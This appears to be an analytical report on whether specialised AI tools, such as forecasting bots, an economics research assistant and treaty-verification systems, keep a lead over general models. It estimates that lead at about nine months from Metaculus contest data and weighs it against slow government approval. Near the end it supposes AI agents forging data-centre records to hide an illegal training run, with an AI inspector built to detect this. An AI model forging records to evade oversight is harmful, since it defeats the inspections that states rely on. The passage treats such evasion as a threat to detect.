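The risk of advancing AI in general depends heavily on the kind of tool a program builds. It is lowest for models trained for one domain, such as AlphaFold or the AI Economist's tax planner. These models can't write code, so any spillover has to come through the methods, money, people and hardware used to build them.

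A general model fine-tuned for a narrow task keeps all its other abilities, and what it learns may help with them. How much it helps probably depends on which part of the task the model learns. OpenForecaster learned only to judge evidence, whereas AlphaBet also learned to search for it, which is closer to a research assistant's work. But better searching contributed little to AlphaBet's improvement, so a developer worried about improving general abilities could leave the searching to ordinary software and lose only part of the benefit.

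A scaffold leaves the model unchanged, so only the surrounding program can spread. Some of that program, such as the code that keeps each river district's secrets separate, would have little use elsewhere. But code that divides a hard question into parts, sends them to several models and combines the answers could help with almost any task.

Forethought has a different reason for favoring scaffolds. People can more easily see what a scaffolded agent is doing than what a model has learned through training, so it suggests encouraging AI developers to build agents this way. But it warns that promoting a whole approach to AI may speed up overall progress more than promoting a single application would, and that an application built on one generation of technology sometimes becomes the foundation of the next. For example, a scaffold written for treaty negotiators could stop being peripheral to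 AI progress if it worked well enough for everyone else to adopt it.

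## How long a specialised tool stays ahead of general models

Suppose a program spends $5 million on a system that forecasts whether treaties will hold, and nine months later a general model does so just as well. The program has bought nine months of better forecasts. Whether the spending was worthwhile depends on what people did with those forecasts and whether anything else the program made is still useful.

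### Why a lead may not last

Forethought uses the term "futility dynamics" for the ways such an effort can end up having no effect. One is that companies may already be doing the work. Accurate forecasts make money, so investors already have a reason to fund AI forecasters. In July 2026, Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that a founder's AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A program that funds the same work may just displace what companies would have done. If companies would have hired 20 engineers to build a forecaster and the program pays for ten, the companies may hire only ten themselves.

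Automation can also make early work cheap to repeat. A program might pay people $1 million to label negotiation transcripts in 2027, and a general model might do the same job for $20,000 in 2029. The program would have had two years' use of the labels but no permanent advantage.

The technology a tool is built on may also change. Deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete. Similarly, a new general model may not work with an old scaffold, or may not need it.

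Forethought thinks the effort can still be worthwhile despite these problems. A short lead can be vital during a major challenge, and early gains sometimes lead to more. Companies may take a year or two to react to a program. A program can also choose tools with few paying customers, or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as trials with human participants.

The strength of this reply depends on how long the lead lasts. Most governments could test a tool and start using it within three years, but almost none could do so within three weeks.

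### Measuring the lead in forecasting

Forecasting has the best measurements, because Metaculus enters plain bots in its own contests. According to Metaculus, each bot searches the internet, gives the results to a general model with a prompt of about 30 lines, asks for five forecasts and submits a combination of them. The prompt has stayed much the same since 2024. If another entrant uses the same model and scores higher, the difference probably comes from the entrant's scaffold.

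In early 2025 the scaffolds seemed to matter little. A plain bot running OpenAI's o1 won a contest of 45 bots, and the plain GPT-4o bot, which had come 4th in the third quarter of 2024, came 44th. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the results for Metaculus, concluded that the underlying model was the most important factor. One developer gave up after nine months of work because a one-line request to the newest model did better.

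But a bot called twsummerbot, which also used GPT-4o, came 8th and scored 11 more points per question than the plain GPT-4o bot. Most entrants had avoided o1 because of its cost, so the contest couldn't show how much a good scaffold would add to the best model available. A plain bot still came second of 96 in the next contest, and Metaculus again concluded that the model mattered more than the scaffold.

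By autumn 2025 most developers had switched to frontier models, the most capable of the time, and 34 of the 39 who answered a survey used one. With the differences between developers' models largely gone, Metaculus found that the choice of scaffold mattered much more. The top five scaffolded bots beat their plain baseline by 5 to 11 points per question. Ten points means assigning roughly 10% more probability to the outcome that occurred.

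To convert points into time, Metaculus (2026) plotted the scores of plain models against their release dates. GPT-5.1, which came out 18 months after GPT-4o, scored about 16 points higher, and the overall trend was about 0.9 points a month. The lead is then

months ahead = scaffold's gain in points / plain models' gain per month

At 0.9 points a month, a gain of 5 points is worth about 6 months and a gain of 11 points is worth about 12. Metaculus summarises this as nine months, and its *FutureEval* (2026) adds that the gain comes only with the right underlying model.

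This estimate is rough. Metaculus compared the five bots that had done best, and some of them had probably been lucky. In spring 2026, the plausible range for a top-ten bot's average score was about 8.5 points wide, equivalent to more than nine months of progress. Scores also depend on the other entrants, so a point in a contest may not equal a point on the trend line. General models also may not keep improving at the same rate.

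Alexander gave a lower figure in November 2026, writing that general models were "only about six months behind" specialised forecasters. Alexander had recently talked to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, but the post includes no calculation, so the figure is an informed judgement rather than a second measurement. Six months is within Metaculus's range, so it doesn't show that the lead has shrunk. In July, several people in the field had told Alexander that nine months was too low.

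The spring 2026 contest doesn't settle whether the lead is growing. The best plain bot came 18th, and Metaculus notes that this was the first season in which none of its own bots reached the top ten. But 18th of 173 entrants is in the top 10.4%, about the same as the best plain bot's result in autumn (14th of 134). The spring bot also ran on GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed developers who answered the survey used the newer GPT-5.4, so part of their advantage came from a better general model.

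It is also unclear which part of a scaffold produces the lead. Metaculus compared 33 features of the spring bots with their scores. Using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation, at 0.42, but no feature was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Searching repeatedly instead of once may help, since a modified Metaculus bot that did so in autumn 2025 came 10th, four places above the best plain one. If repeated searching does help, general models that do it without a special scaffold will remove some of the lead.

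### Keeping a lead by renewing it

A scaffold's lead runs out only if its developers leave it on the same model. Suppose a plain model scores 20 points and a scaffold raises that to 28. If the developers do nothing, newer plain models will reach 28 in about nine months. If they move the scaffold to each new model and it still adds 8 points, they stay about nine months ahead for as long as they keep doing this.

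Some of the top ten bots of autumn 2025 took less than 40 hours to build, and hobbyists made seven of the top ten in spring 2026, so a small program could afford to renew its lead. But if hobbyists can build a leading forecaster in their spare time, a funder should ask whether a program is needed. The case for funding is stronger for a tool hobbyists are unlikely to build, such as a forecaster that two rival governments would both agree to consult.

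Training a specialised model has given less of a lead over the best general models. According to Metaculus's review, fine-tuning has brought small open models close to the previous generation of commercial models. The company Mantic did better with a larger open model, which matched Gemini 3 Pro, a leading general model. Nobody has published a test of how much fine-tuning would improve a frontier model's forecasts, which would require help from the company that owns the model.

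### A comparison in economics

Few other domains have even this much evidence. *AgentEconomist* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a specialised research assistant for economics with general models. A user gives AgentEconomist a vague idea, such as that government support for innovation raises household spending. The system searches a database of more than 13,000 papers, proposes a precise hypothesis, and tests it in a simulated economy.

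Fifteen people with backgrounds in economics, public policy or related fields took part, and 14 provided usable records. Each gave the same idea to AgentEconomist and to the general model they thought strongest, usually GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. They then rated the hypotheses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. For grounding in the literature, AgentEconomist averaged 4.50 and the general models averaged 3.11. For novelty and insight, the averages were 4.05 and 3.12. An AI judge also preferred AgentEconomist on both qualities, but rated the general models slightly higher for clarity.

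These ratings cover only the hypotheses. Chen and colleagues told the raters to ignore the simulation's results and any discussion of policy, so the comparison can't show which system would give a finance ministry better advice. The raters had also used both systems and may have favoured the one that offered more help.

The ratings also don't show how many months ahead AgentEconomist is, because the study doesn't measure how fast general models are improving on the same scale. Its lead on these two qualities would be about 9 to 14 months if general models gained 0.1 points a month, but only 3 to 5 months if they gained 0.3. To measure that rate, the researchers would have to give the same ideas to each new general model and have people rate the results without knowing which system wrote them.

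Chen and colleagues attribute much of the advantage in grounding to the database of papers. A general model connected to the same database might catch up without becoming more capable.

### What ages and what lasts

Prompts probably lose their advantage fastest. Metaculus found that a better prompt can't make an older model perform as well as a current one, and that prompts make less difference with stronger models. A trained model also falls behind as its knowledge goes out of date. Metaculus cites the Daily Oracle benchmark, on which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions about the news fell by 21.5% over four years. Giving the models recent articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

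Records of past events last much longer. A careful record of which ceasefires held in 2026 will still be correct in 2036. A forecasting question stops being a blind test once its answer is public, so a program also needs a way to keep producing new ones. Metaculus released questions two hours apart in its spring contest. Its years of results from nearly identical plain bots also make it possible to estimate a scaffold's lead in months.

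Trust and legal access may last longest, because a more capable model doesn't acquire them automatically. If the twelve river districts agree to let a neutral body hold their confidential water records, the body can replace its AI model every year and keep the agreement. Such access could also matter a great deal for forecasting. Metaculus found no study that had tested bots on an organisation's internal questions using its private documents, and suspects bots would do worse on these than on public questions.

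The more durable a program's output is, the more likely general developers are to benefit from it too. For example, xAI and Google DeepMind enter their own systems in ForecastBench. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a Google DeepMind entry was for a time the only one ranked above the superforecasters on the benchmark's data-series questions. Specialised companies later overtook it. Any developer can use a good question set to find where its system is weak, and can train on old questions. A program that publishes one may therefore shorten its own tool's lead.

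A funder who only wants better treaty forecasts needn't mind if general models catch up, since it makes little difference who provides the forecasts. A funder worried about spillover, or about relying on a company that one of the parties distrusts, has more reason to object. The program could protect its lead by keeping its records private and testing other developers' systems on them without releasing the answers, but rival states would then find it harder to check that the test was fair.

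### When nine months is enough

Suppose AI agents become able in June 2028 to forge a data centre's records well enough to hide an illegal training run. A specialised AI inspector can detect such forgeries from January 2028, and general models can from October 2028. The specialised inspector has a nine-month lead, but two states must test and approve either system before they use it.

| Time needed for approval | Specialised inspector in use | General model in use |
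|---|---|---|
| 3 months | April 2028 | January 2029 |
| 12 months | January 2029 | October 2029 |

If approval takes three months, the states have a specialised inspector two months before the forgeries begin, whereas a general model would arrive seven months too late. The specialised inspector arrives before the forgeries only if approval takes less than five months. If approval takes twelve months, it arrives seven months late, which is still better than the sixteen months for a general model.

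If approval takes twelve months, the specialised inspector comes into use in January 2029, three months after general models catch up, so the states never get to use it while it is ahead. It can still help them if they approve a procedure for inspections and not just one model. They could then put a general model through a short retest and have it working soon after January 2029, whereas a full approval started in October 2028 would take until October 2029.

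The program could do even better by starting the approval process before its inspector is ready. If the states began in May 2027 with an imperfect prototype, they could finish in May 2028, a month before the forgeries. They would still need to test the final version, but they could settle the legal terms, access to records and rules for disputes while the engineers improved it.

Metaculus now considers adoption a bigger obstacle for forecasting than accuracy. It says prediction markets inside companies have failed because of their cost, the difficulty of writing questions and the disruption they caused. Governments are likely to be slower to adopt a tool that reads their secrets. Forethought recommends building the tools with the fewest paying customers, partly because companies won't build them soon, but some of these are the tools that states would take longest to approve. For those, a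 lead of 6 to 12 months is probably too short unless the approval process starts first.
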